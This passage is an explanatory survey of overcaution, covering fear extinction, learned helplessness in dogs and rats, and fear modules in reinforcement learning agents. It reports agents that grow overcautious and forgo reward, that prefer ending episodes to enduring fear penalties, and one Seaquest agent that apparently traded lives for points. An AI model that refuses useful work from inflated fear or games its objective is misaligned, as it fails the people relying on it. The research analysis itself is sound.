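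Therapists have often told patients to stay in the frightening situation until their fear subsides. The advice comes from two-factor theory, which implies that leaving while still afraid would reward the escape. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether their fear was high or low when they left. This is easier to explain if patients improve by learning that the expected harm does not happen, which they can do while still afraid.

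A therapist can also stop the patient from carrying out the avoidance, a method called response prevention, though this may be unpleasant at first. In an experiment cited in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (2015), people who had learned to prevent shocks became afraid again when the experimenters took away the means of prevention. The paper argues that low-effort avoidance, such as clicking a button in an experiment or carrying pills in daily life, is especially persistent and can leave a patient open to relapse.

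Such persistence can be reasonable. By the impala's rule, p > C/H, even a very unlikely harm can justify a precaution that takes almost no effort. Suppose a person starts by expecting a shock with a probability of 0.75 and has a learning rate of 0.3. If pressing a button is a fifth as bad as a shock, they should stop pressing after 4 trials without a shock. If it is a thousandth as bad, they should stop after 19. An experimenter who sees someone still pressing a button that takes almost no effort therefore can't conclude that the person is overcautious, or even still afraid. The habit becomes a problem when the precaution also hides the evidence, as the pill does.

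### How mice learn to ignore a looming shadow

These experiments concern learned fears, but animals can also learn to suppress an inborn one. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) studied how mice stop running from the looming disc. Mice that can reach a shelter often keep fleeing from the disc over several sessions, although nothing ever attacks them. Mederos and colleagues therefore used a form of response prevention, blocking the way to the shelter with a barrier and showing the disc repeatedly, faint at first and then darker. When they removed the barrier and showed the disc at full contrast, the mice rarely ran.

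To find out which parts of the brain this learning needs, they used light to switch off the higher visual areas, regions of the cortex that process what the primary visual cortex passes on. They did this at three different times:

| When the higher visual areas were off | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Before any learning | Fled from the disc as usual |
| During training with the barrier | Failed to learn, and kept fleeing afterwards |
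| Only after training | Stayed put, as they had learned to |

The cortex was therefore necessary for learning but not for the inborn reaction or the learned behaviour afterwards, so the memory had to be stored elsewhere. The higher visual areas send signals to the superior colliculus, which detects the looming shape, and to the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small region deep in the brain whose cells mostly inhibit other cells. Cutting off the signals to the geniculate nucleus during training prevented learning, while cutting off those to the colliculus made no difference.

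Further tests showed that the geniculate nucleus holds the change. When Mederos and colleagues silenced it in trained mice, the mice ran from the disc again, and when the silencing stopped, they went back to ignoring the disc. Silencing might simply have made the mice jumpier, so the team also targeted only the cells that receive signals from the higher visual areas. Activating these cells stopped untrained mice from fleeing, and destroying them before training impaired learning.

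Recordings from the same cells throughout training suggest that neighbouring cells inhibit them at first. During training, the recorded cells seem to release endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, which weaken this inhibition. The cells then respond more strongly to the disc and inhibit the colliculus, so the mouse stays where it is. Drugs that blocked endocannabinoids in this region prevented learning without changing how readily untrained mice fled. A drug that imitated endocannabinoids there stopped untrained mice from fleeing.

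Most of the behavioural tests used only 6 to 15 mice per group, but several methods produced the same result. Training evidently teaches the mouse to suppress its inborn reaction without erasing it, since the reaction returns as soon as the geniculate nucleus is silenced. This resembles extinction, in which a new memory suppresses an old fear, although Mederos and colleagues think the two probably use different circuits. They also suggest that faults in this pathway might contribute to anxiety disorders and that strengthening it might treat them, but nobody has tested this in people.

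### Safe in one place

The brake may work only where the animal learned it. In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026) showed mice a small disc gliding across the ceiling like a cruising hawk, which makes them freeze rather than run. One group saw it 130 times in nine minutes, again with gradually increasing contrast. Afterwards, these mice froze in 30% of trials, compared with 93% for mice that had only explored the box. The effect lasted at least a week and held when the disc crossed the ceiling in another direction.

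Training had little effect on freezing when the surroundings changed. Qi and colleagues trained mice either in a box with patterned walls or in one with bare walls and bubble wrap on the floor. Mice tested in the box where they had trained froze in 30% of trials. Those tested in the other box froze in 89%, about as often as mice with no training. This second group had still learned from the training, because they froze in only 26% of trials when they returned to their training box the next day. Back in the other box several days later, they froze in 85%.

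Freezing and running rely on partly separate pathways, so the mice that Mederos and colleagues trained might not show the same pattern. Qi and colleagues did not record from the brain either, so their suggestion that the hippocampus and amygdala supply the information about place is a guess. But the behaviour looks very much like the return of an extinguished fear in a new setting. This could be sensible for a mouse, since a harmless shadow in one field is little evidence about the hawks over the next. It is also a reason for patients to practise in several places, because someone who has become calm around dogs in a therapist's office may still be afraid of them in the park.

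## Is learned helplessness a form of overcaution?

People with phobias work hard to avoid harmless things, whereas animals with learned helplessness put up with harm they could easily escape. These animals become passive after a period of harm they could not stop, and they stay passive in new situations where acting would help. Whether this counts as overcaution depends on what carries over to the new situations, and the discoverers of the effect have changed their minds about that.

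### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, found the effect by accident, as Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability*. They had taught dogs to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks, and most later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different apparatus. Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, left out the tone and got the same result. They strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them 64 five-second shocks that the dogs could not stop. The next day they put each dog in a box divided by a barrier as high as its shoulder. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. It lasted until the dog jumped the barrier or 50 seconds had passed.

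Eight dogs that had never been in the hammock failed to escape on 16 of their 80 trials. Eight that had been shocked in the hammock failed on 68, and five of them never escaped at all. They yelped and ran about at first, then went quiet and sat through the rest. They were able to jump, since some crossed the barrier between trials. Even a dog that escaped once often went back to sitting through the shocks.

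Raising the current in the box from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamps made no clear difference, which suggests the dogs had not just become used to shock. Overmier and Seligman also paralysed some dogs with the drug curare during the hammock shocks, so that they could not learn to dull the pain by tensing their muscles, a habit that might later have interfered with jumping. These dogs still failed on 47 of 80 trials, compared with 13 for dogs that had received only curare.

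### Separating control from shock

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) used three groups of eight dogs to test whether the damage came from the shocks themselves or from the dogs' lack of control over them. Dogs in the first group could end each hammock shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second, "yoked" group had the same panels, but pressing did nothing, and each of their shocks lasted as long as the first group's had on average. The third group had no shocks in the hammock. Since the first two groups received equally strong shocks for the same total time, any difference between them should be due to control. All the dogs had ten trials in the box the next day.

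| Shocks in the hammock | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked, inescapable | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| None | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the first group for not learning to use the panel, while equally slow learners would have stayed in the yoked group. But even if both of those dogs had gone on to fail, only 2 of 10 dogs in the first group would have failed, compared with 6 of 8 in the yoked group.

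Earlier control over shock also protected dogs from helplessness, an effect that Seligman and Maier later called immunization. Nine dogs learned to escape in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. Back in the box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had never had the hammock shocks, while nine dogs that had the hammock shocks without the early training did badly over 40 trials. The immunized dogs had also pressed the useless panels in the hammock more than the untrained dogs did. They had become more persistent in a place where they had never had control, which remembering that jumping worked in the box would not explain. Another nine dogs, whose first shocks in the box were inescapable, gained no protection.

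*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that about two thirds of roughly 150 dogs became helpless after inescapable shock, while the rest escaped normally. About 5% of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspect that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explain the difference. Consistent with this, *Nontransient learned helplessness* (Seligman and Groves, 1970) found that beagles raised in cages were more susceptible than mongrels of unknown history, though the breeds may differ in other ways.

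The effect also depends on the task. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), rats that had received inescapable shocks had no trouble pressing a lever once to end a shock, but did poorly when it took three presses. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found a similar effect in people. Inescapable noise and unsolvable problems each made people worse at both escaping noise and solving anagrams, so the passivity spread between dissimilar tasks.

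### The original theory

Maier and Seligman defined control by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability that the shock ends if the animal does a particular thing, and the other is the probability that it ends if the animal doesn't. The animal has no control when, for everything it can do,

p(relief | act) = p(relief | no act)

If a shock ends half the time when a dog jumps and a fifth of the time when it stays put, the dog has some control. In the hammock, a yoked dog's shock was just as likely to end whether or not the dog made any particular response. According to the theory, the dog learned this and expected the same elsewhere, so it had less reason to try jumping in the box. When a jump did work, the dog was slow to connect it with the relief.

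This theory doesn't explain why the effect usually fades so soon. When Overmier and Seligman tested dogs 48 hours after the shocks in the hammock, the dogs failed only 18 of 80 trials, about the same as dogs without earlier shocks. A dog that has learned that acting is useless should still know it two days later. But the passivity can last longer. When Seligman and Maier retested their six helpless dogs after a week, five failed every trial. These dogs had received shocks in the box that ended by themselves, which gave them more evidence that relief came whatever they did. Seligman and Groves also found that dogs still failed a week after repeated sessions in the hammock, but not a week after a single session.

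After inescapable shock, rats also ate less, slept badly, fought less and learned new fears more strongly. The theory did not readily account for these effects either, because none of them obviously follows from expecting one's actions to fail.

### Passivity as the default

In 2016, Steven Maier and Martin Seligman reversed their theory. They now think that prolonged pain produces passivity without any learning, and that an animal becomes active again by learning that it has control. Baratta and colleagues review the evidence, which comes mostly from rats in a version of the three-group design. The rats receive tail shocks, which one group can end by turning a wheel.

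The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that sends the chemical messenger serotonin to many parts of the brain. In the amygdala, this serotonin strengthens fear. In the periaqueductal grey, the region that starts a mouse's run from a looming disc, it inhibits escape. Control has its effect through the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which can switch on inhibitory cells in the raphe. Researchers tested both parts of this circuit by turning them on and off:

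| What the researchers did | How the rats behaved later |
|---|---|
| Destroyed the raphe, or inhibited its serotonin cells during inescapable shocks or during the later test | Without the usual effects of inescapable shock |
| Activated the serotonin cells without any shock | As if they had received inescapable shocks |
| Silenced the prefrontal cortex during escapable shocks | As if the shocks had been inescapable |
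| Activated the prefrontal cortex during inescapable shocks | As if they had had control |

The two prefrontal experiments are the most informative. In one, rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex turned the wheel as well as other rats but got no benefit from controlling the shocks. In the other, activating the prefrontal cortex gave rats that benefit even though they had no control.

The newer account also explains why the passivity fades. Inescapable shock floods the raphe with serotonin, which weakens the receptors that normally restrain its cells. For the few days until the receptors recover, even mild stress releases a lot of serotonin. Immunization lasts much longer because it changes the prefrontal pathway. Rats that had control over shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. In another experiment, rats that had control over shocks were protected a week later against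 the effects of defeat by another rat. The two experiences took place on different floors with different experimenters, so memory of a particular box can't explain the protection.

Some effects of shock are the same whether or not the rat can stop it. Stress hormones rise just as much, and the rat's preference for sugar water and its wheel running drop just as much. Shock also strengthens defensive reactions to innate threats in both cases. Earlier control weakens learned fear and speeds up its extinction, but it doesn't reduce freezing at the smell of a predator. Experience of control may therefore help with a learned fear and leave an inborn aversion unchanged.

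*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that there is not enough evidence to conclude that helplessness is unlearned, because an animal could learn that it lacks control even if learning that it has control works through the prefrontal cortex. The paper also points out that laboratory rats may never have had an expectation of control to lose. It proposes giving animals a long period of control and then taking it away. But this is close to the sequence that immunized Seligman and Maier's dogs, so it might well produce less helplessness.

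### Female rats and people

Nearly all the experiments on this circuit used male rats. Females learn to turn the wheel to stop the shock just as well, but Baratta and colleagues report that this control doesn't protect them. Females seem to learn the action as a habit, a fixed response to a situation, while males use a goal-directed system that tracks whether the action works. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females switched to the goal-directed system and control protected them too. Interfering with that system in males removed the protection. Control therefore seems to protect a rat only if its brain registers that its action stopped the shock.

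Evidence for the same circuit in people is weaker. In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021) scanned pairs of volunteers. Both members of a pair received the same shocks and loud noises, but only one could end them. Two regions involved in anxiety, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and the anterior insula, responded less in the volunteers with control. But both groups sweated equally, and a stronger response to control in the medial frontal cortex appeared only at a relaxed statistical threshold. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether control reduces the brain's response to pain.

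### Helplessness as a prior belief

The original theory is easy to express in Bayesian terms, in which a learner starts with a prior belief and adjusts it to the evidence. In 2009 Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan modelled helplessness as a prior belief that one's actions have little control over what happens. In *Learned helplessness and generalization* (2013), Lieder, Goodman and Huys examined how such a belief spreads to new situations.

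Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog starts out 90% sure that it can do something about a shock. If it is right, each attempt has a 0.3 probability of being followed by relief. If it is wrong, relief still follows an attempt by coincidence with a probability of 0.1. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the dog has control by 0.7/0.9. After 20 failures in the hammock, the odds are

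(0.9/0.1) × (0.7/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 0.059

or a probability of about 0.06. The dog is now nearly sure that it has no control, and in the hammock it is correct.

The dog's behavior in the box depends on how similar the box seems to the hammock. If the dog gives 80% weight to what it learned in the hammock and 20% to its original belief, it puts the probability of control at 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.23. With control, an attempt raises the chance of relief by 0.2, so on average the dog expects an attempt to raise it by about 0.046. If relief is worth 10 and the effort of an attempt counts as a loss of 1, the expected benefit of trying is only 0.46, so the dog sits still. If it gave the hammock only 20% weight, the probability of control would be about 0.73 and the expected benefit about 1.46, so the dog would jump.

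The same numbers reproduce the dogs' failure to profit from a successful jump. One success triples the odds of control, which raises the probability from 0.22 to 0.46, but trying is then worth only 0.93, so the dog needs a second success to make it worthwhile. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, cured helpless dogs by repeatedly compelling them to make the response that ended the shock, which would supply the missing successes. The calculation also fits immunization. A dog that starts out 99% sure of control, because it has escaped shocks before, still puts the probability at 0.51 in the box after the same 20 failures, just enough to make it try. But the calculation does not predict recovery after two days of rest, since the dog has had no new evidence.

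A low estimate of control can also discourage thought. Lieder and colleagues, in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, find that mental effort is worth less to an agent that believes it has little control, because working out the best action helps little if no action matters much.

Some evidence suggests that people carry such beliefs between tasks. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, the model that best fitted people's choices used a single prior about active avoidance for each person, both when they could win and when they could lose. People with a more optimistic prior reported slightly better moods.

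The belief behind learned helplessness may be less about control than about how often trying is rewarded. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2014) found that the frequency of rewards for exploring mattered more than control did. *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (Hew and Bramley) found the opposite with 93 people who moved sliders to keep a changing number within a target range. Some had little control during training, but everyone had the same control in the test. Those who had little control earlier made about 4.6 fewer adjustments per 30-step round, while the width of the target range, which affected how easily people scored, made no difference. But low control presumably also meant that adjustments were rewarded less often during training, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

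### Danger or futility?

*Functional and Dysfunctional Neuroplasticity in Learning to Cope with Stress* describes helplessness as passive coping that an animal generalizes to new situations it might be able to escape. Phobias often also spread from one situation to others, but a person with a phobia typically overestimates a danger or gives it too much weight, while a helpless animal underestimates what it could achieve by acting. An impala that thought running was useless would stay where it was even if it were certain that a lion was coming.

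Helplessness is therefore not overcaution in the strict sense, since a helpless dog does not avoid the shocks. But the two can look alike. A deer that stays in its thicket while the herd drinks may be afraid of wolves, or it may have found so many streams dry that it no longer expects to find water. An artificial agent that stops acting under a penalty could likewise be avoiding danger or have learned that nothing it does helps. The two need different remedies, because exposure therapy lets a frightened person learn that a situation is safe, while the dog's box really is dangerous and the dog needs to learn that it can escape by jumping.

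If the newer account is right, helplessness may not be generalization in the usual sense. A belief learned in the hammock should affect a dog less in places that resemble the hammock less, whereas oversensitive serotonin cells should make an animal passive under any new stress for a few days, wherever it is. The hammock and the box looked quite different, but this doesn't rule out a learned belief, because dogs were shocked in both, and the shock could have been enough to bring the belief to mind.

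An animal can also have both problems at once. Inescapable shock can make rats less likely to escape from later harm. It also makes them learn new fears more strongly and lose them more slowly, so they can become more afraid of harmless things.

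## What happens when a learning agent is given a fear module?

Many artificial agents can forget a danger once they have learned to avoid it, whereas an animal may go on fearing it for years. One remedy is a fear module, a separate part of the agent that predicts which states are dangerous and lowers their value. An early design, intrinsic fear, dates from 2016. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works and what it can guarantee.

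### Why a deep Q-learner forgets

Q-learning is temporal-difference learning applied to Q(s, a), the value of an action in a given state. After each step, the estimate moves towards this target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, each combination of state and action has its own entry. The entry for stepping off a cliff stays low as long as the agent avoids the cliff, just as the deer's low value for the stream did. Most problems have too many states for a table, so a deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the values with a neural network. All the estimates share the same network, so training on one state can change the estimates for others.

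A DQN stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. If the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, then once the agent has learned to avoid the cliff and taken 100,000 safe steps, the buffer contains no falls. Training no longer keeps the estimated value of the cliff edge low, so the estimate eventually drifts and the agent walks off the cliff again. Keeping every experience only delays this, because falls make up an ever smaller share of the samples. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because it leaves the buffer along with the falls. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to keep avoiding them.

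### How intrinsic fear works

Intrinsic fear adds a second network that learns only to recognize danger. The designer must be able to tell when a catastrophe has happened, but doesn't need to know what leads to one. The method has four parts:

1. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is the *fear radius*. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer.
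2. After every step, the fear network trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, learning to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety. Its output F(s) is supposed to be the probability that state s will lead to catastrophe within the fear radius.
3. The agent subtracts this output, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the target for its Q-values: y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).
4. The penalty weight starts at zero and rises gradually to its full value, which makes training more stable.

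If λ is 40 and the network gives the next state a score of 0.5, the target falls by 20. The danger buffer keeps its contents, so the fear network continues to train on catastrophes long after the agent stops having them.

The same design makes the agent prone to overcaution in two ways. First, half of every batch is dangerous, even if only one state in 100 is dangerous in practice, so the scores are too high. At that rate, a state that is equally common in both buffers scores 0.5, although its true chance of leading to catastrophe is about 1%, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a chance of about 8%. Second, the danger buffer keeps states that were dangerous only because the agent was still unskilled. The agent may later learn to pass through them safely and add them to the safe buffer, but the old examples continue to raise their scores.

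### A hill, a pole and three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game, Adventure Seeker, to show the forgetting. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. On each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and receives a reward equal to its position. If the player goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right when below some height and left when above it.

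A DQN quickly learns not to fall off, but later forgets. With further training, it ends up always moving right, presumably because higher ground gives more reward everywhere it still visits. With a fear radius of 5 and a penalty weight of 40, phased in over 1,000 steps, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped falling off within 14 runs.

The second test was Cart-Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An ordinary DQN kept dropping the pole or running off the screen at a constant rate. Intrinsic fear did far better, but only with a radius of 20. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the failed runs, the fear network predicted danger only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. In the successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which let the agent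 distinguish slightly risky states from hopeless ones. Training the DQN more often on past catastrophes, without a fear network, did not help.

Lipton and colleagues also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe and using a radius of 5 and a weight of 0.5:

| Game | Effect of intrinsic fear |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | More reward and fewer deaths |
| Freeway | Rapid learning, where an ordinary DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes |
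| Seaquest | More reward, but about as many deaths |

Fear can make an agent more competent, as in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent scores only when it reaches the other side, so early on the fear penalty is almost its only guide to which moves are bad. In Seaquest, however, the module failed at its main purpose. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. A weight of 0.5 may also have been too small to discourage this.

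### How much reward can fear cost?

Subtracting a penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximize, so it could lead to a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the states within the fear radius of a catastrophe. Then

average reward with fear ≥ best possible average reward − λε

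If the agent followed the original best policy, the penalties would reduce its average reward by at most λε. The policy that is best with penalties included must score at least that well. Removing the penalties can only raise its score, so the policy's real average reward is within λε of the best possible.

If the best policy never needs to enter the danger zone, the agent loses no reward by adding fear. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty weight λ grows. With λ = 40, if the best policy spends 0.1% of its time in danger, the agent could lose up to 0.04 per step. At 2.5%, the limit reaches 1, the full range of possible rewards, so the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

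The hill probably falls outside the guarantee. By a rough calculation with γ = 0.99, the best policy without fear keeps the agent at a height of about 0.95, which is right at the edge of the danger zone when the fear radius is 5. Noise would then push the agent into the zone far more than 2.5% of the time. The actual loss is still small, since an agent that stays just below the zone loses only a few hundredths of its reward.

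A second theorem shows that, with an imperfect fear network, the loss shrinks as the network is trained on more examples. But the proof averages the network's errors over the states the fearful agent visits. An error that keeps the agent away from a harmless, rewarding place may do the most damage, and such a place would hardly count in that average.

### Widening the fear radius

The hill can also illustrate the effect of too wide a fear radius, using calculated figures rather than results from the experiment. Ignoring the noise, a player k steps from the right-hand edge is at a height of 1 − 0.01k, so with a fear radius of k steps, the danger zone begins at that height. A similar zone covers the left-hand end.

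| Fear radius | Danger zones | Highest reward per step outside them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 0.05 and above 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | Below 0.20 and above 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | Below 0.40 and above 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | The whole hill | None |

Increasing the radius from 5 to 20 reduces the reward by 0.15 per step and prevents almost nothing. If a player at 0.95 turns left, the noise has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying them over the right-hand edge. But Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20, because a tilting pole takes longer to correct. The right radius depends on how much warning the agent needs, so a value that works in one task can make the agent reckless or overcautious in another.

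At a radius of 50, no position on the hill counts as safe. If the fear network gave every position a score of 1, each step would bring a penalty of 40 and a reward of at most 1. Falling off brings the penalty only once and ends the episode, so the agent would get the highest total reward by jumping off.

### Varying how easily fear fires

A fear module can also learn from examples of danger without the agent having to die first. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, using a simulated street scene where an agent must walk along a sidewalk to reach a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that it made a mistake.

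Sanchez and colleagues gave a memory network 38 short sequences of views that led towards the road and 38 that did not. As the agent walked, the network compared its last three views with the stored ones. If they resembled a dangerous sequence closely enough, the agent received a negative reward. The researchers varied how much similarity was needed to trigger this penalty. At a low threshold, the agent was penalized even when its views only vaguely resembled danger, while a high threshold required a close match. They compare the low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, in which, on their account, people also store irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. A low threshold therefore acts much like a wide generalization gradient in people.

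The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes. An episode could last at most 150 steps.

| Type of fear | Episode length | Fear penalty per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |
| Single images instead of sequences | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |

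Sanchez and colleagues write that the low threshold generally produced the longest episodes and that a higher threshold helped the agent solve the task. Their figures support neither claim. The middle threshold produced the longest episodes, although the 6.7-step gap between the middle and low thresholds is smaller than the variation reported for either. Average task reward was close to zero at every threshold. For comparison, they cite a method that starts from a known good policy and scores 0.769.

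The agent seemed to stay out of the road longer with the low and middle thresholds than with no fear. But the experiment can't establish whether fear made the agent less competent, because the agent without fear never reached the goal either. The comparison with anxiety is therefore only an analogy. A fair test would need a task that the agent can do well without fear.

### When a penalty makes dying the better option

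The last row of the table shows a different failure. The network compared single images, an approach that Sanchez and colleagues call stimulus-based, and gave at least a small penalty for whatever the agent saw, so the agent was penalized for every step it stayed alive. The penalty averaged about 0.49 per step, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. Walking to the goal was therefore worthwhile only if it was no more than two steps away. Otherwise the agent did better by stepping into the road, which stopped the penalties, and its episodes were about half as long as those of an agent with no fear.

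A designer can try to prevent this by making death worse than any life spent in fear. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does so for a driving agent whose fear combines the predicted chance of an accident with the agent's uncertainty. It assigns a crash a value of −c, with c large enough that any drive ending in a crash should be worth less than any safe one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, the weight on fear is 1 and a crash becomes unavoidable at most ten steps before it happens, the paper's formula gives c ≈ 11.7.

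However, the derivation subtracts fear only once for the whole drive, whereas the learning rule subtracts it at every step. A car that drove safely but with maximum fear and no reward would accumulate a value of −99, far worse than the −11.7 for crashing. The safeguard therefore works only if fear is occasional, because a module that fires everywhere can still make the agent prefer a crash.

### Settling for the safe goal

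*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of competence lost to fear. In one small grid world, the agent can reach either of two equally distant goals. The more valuable goal lies behind a corridor lined with lava. The other is in the open but worth only 0.15 times as much. Prasad penalized the agent for having threats in view and increased the penalty's weight in steps.

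The last column below is a calculation from Prasad's figures, assuming that the valuable goal is worth 1 and that the agent always reaches one of the two goals.

| Penalty weight | Share of choices for the valuable goal | Average value collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard agent) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

At the highest weight, the agent loses about four fifths of the value it could collect. Its success rate, the usual measure, doesn't reflect this loss because the agent still always reaches a goal.

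This is overcaution in the strict sense, since there was almost no harm to prevent. Standard agents reached a goal every time, and agents with a bonus for exploring chose the valuable goal every time without falling into the lava. The effect of the smallest penalty weight is uncertain, though. Prasad's fearful agents also had extra inputs to their value estimates. Agents with those inputs but no penalty chose the valuable goal only 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from the 43% for agents with the smallest weight.

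Prasad also checked whether any penalty of this size would have the same effect. Shuffling the penalties so they no longer coincided with visible threats almost eliminated the avoidance. The agent was therefore responding to the link between lava and penalty.

Most of the agents did not recover when the penalty was removed. After further training without it, they chose the valuable goal 20% of the time on average across five runs, which is consistent with one run recovering completely and four not at all. Like the deer after the wolves had left, most never learned that the penalty was gone. Rewarding agents for taking the feared route also failed, because they never went there to receive the reward. Prasad then used a version of response prevention, penalizing the safe route and slowly reducing that penalty to zero. Afterwards, the agents chose the valuable goal 93% of the time. A second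 experiment, in which agents took a long detour around a tile that had given shocks, gave nearly the same result. After the shocks stopped, 20% used the short route, and 90% did so after the exposure treatment.

These are small grid worlds. An attempt to repeat the anxiety result in a three-dimensional world was uninformative because the standard agent already avoided the threat completely, so a penalty could not make it more cautious.

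When each step forward carried a penalty of 0.05 or more, Prasad's agents stopped moving. Unlike the agent on the sidewalk, they could avoid the penalty by standing still.

Fear can also distort how an agent plans a route on a map. In *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a simulated robot learns an aversion to certain places and then takes long detours around them, even when it can see the whole map and a safe, shorter route exists. Howard also describes how a robot could get stuck if it always moved to the least frightening neighbouring square. Suppose square A has a fear value of 0.1 and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The robot moves from A to the 0.3 square. That square's other neighbours both have values of 0.4, so the robot returns to A and goes back and forth forever. A small penalty for undoing the last move would break the loop.

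### Fear in simulated traffic

Driving agents have had better results. Hu and colleagues trained agents on traffic scenes based on recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and tested them on 100 new scenes. They compared their agent with a standard one that had no fear module and with an earlier fear-based design:

| Agent | Successful drives | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
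| No fear | 71.0% | 21.2% | 9.26 m/s |
| Earlier fear-based agent | 83.8% | 12.4% | 8.87 m/s |
| Hu and colleagues' agent | 88.4% | 8.8% | 8.79 m/s |

Fear slowed the cars by about 5% but more than halved collisions, and more cars finished the drive. Part of this improvement came from an expert controller that took over from Hu and colleagues' agent during training whenever its fear was too high, so that the agent could learn from the expert's actions. But the earlier design, without the expert, achieved most of the gain. Hu and colleagues warn that excessive fear makes driving too conservative, and that sensors that are damaged or give misleading readings could trigger needless interventions.

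In a different traffic simulator, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, removed fear from parts of their own agent. One part handles ordinary driving and the other handles emergencies. They tested each part alone at a busy junction:

| Part of the agent | Success with fear | Success without | Reward with fear | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.8 | 82.2 |
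| Emergency driving | 93.3% | 82.0% | 82.6 | 63.3 |

Removing fear did not make the cars faster either. Average trip time stayed at 29.8 seconds for ordinary driving and rose from 23.3 to 26.4 seconds for emergency driving.

Fear helps the driving agent because crashes are common without it, and a car that crashes also fails at its task. Prasad's agents could already handle the lava, so more fear could only reduce their reward.

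Rong and colleagues' full agent also finished faster than the earlier fear-based design at the same junction, in 22.3 seconds compared with 24.9, and succeeded slightly more often. They attribute this to how the two agents calculate fear. The earlier agent attaches fear to a state, so it assigns a crowded junction the same fear whether the car is about to brake or accelerate. The newer agent predicts how dangerous each action would be in the current scene. This explanation is plausible, but the agents differ in many other ways. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* explores another way to make fear more selective, by letting uncertainty control its influence.

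Finding the point at which more fear starts to do harm requires raising the penalty weight in steps, as Prasad did, in a task where the danger is real. Comparing an agent with fear to one without it doesn't show where that point is.

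## How does a safety constraint make an agent stop acting?

Prasad had to try several penalty weights because it is hard to know in advance how heavily danger should count. A designer can avoid choosing a weight by setting a limit on harm and letting the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. But an agent under such a limit can also end up doing nothing, especially if it overestimates how dangerous the useful actions are.

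### Setting a limit on harm

A constrained decision process gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost measures only harm, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

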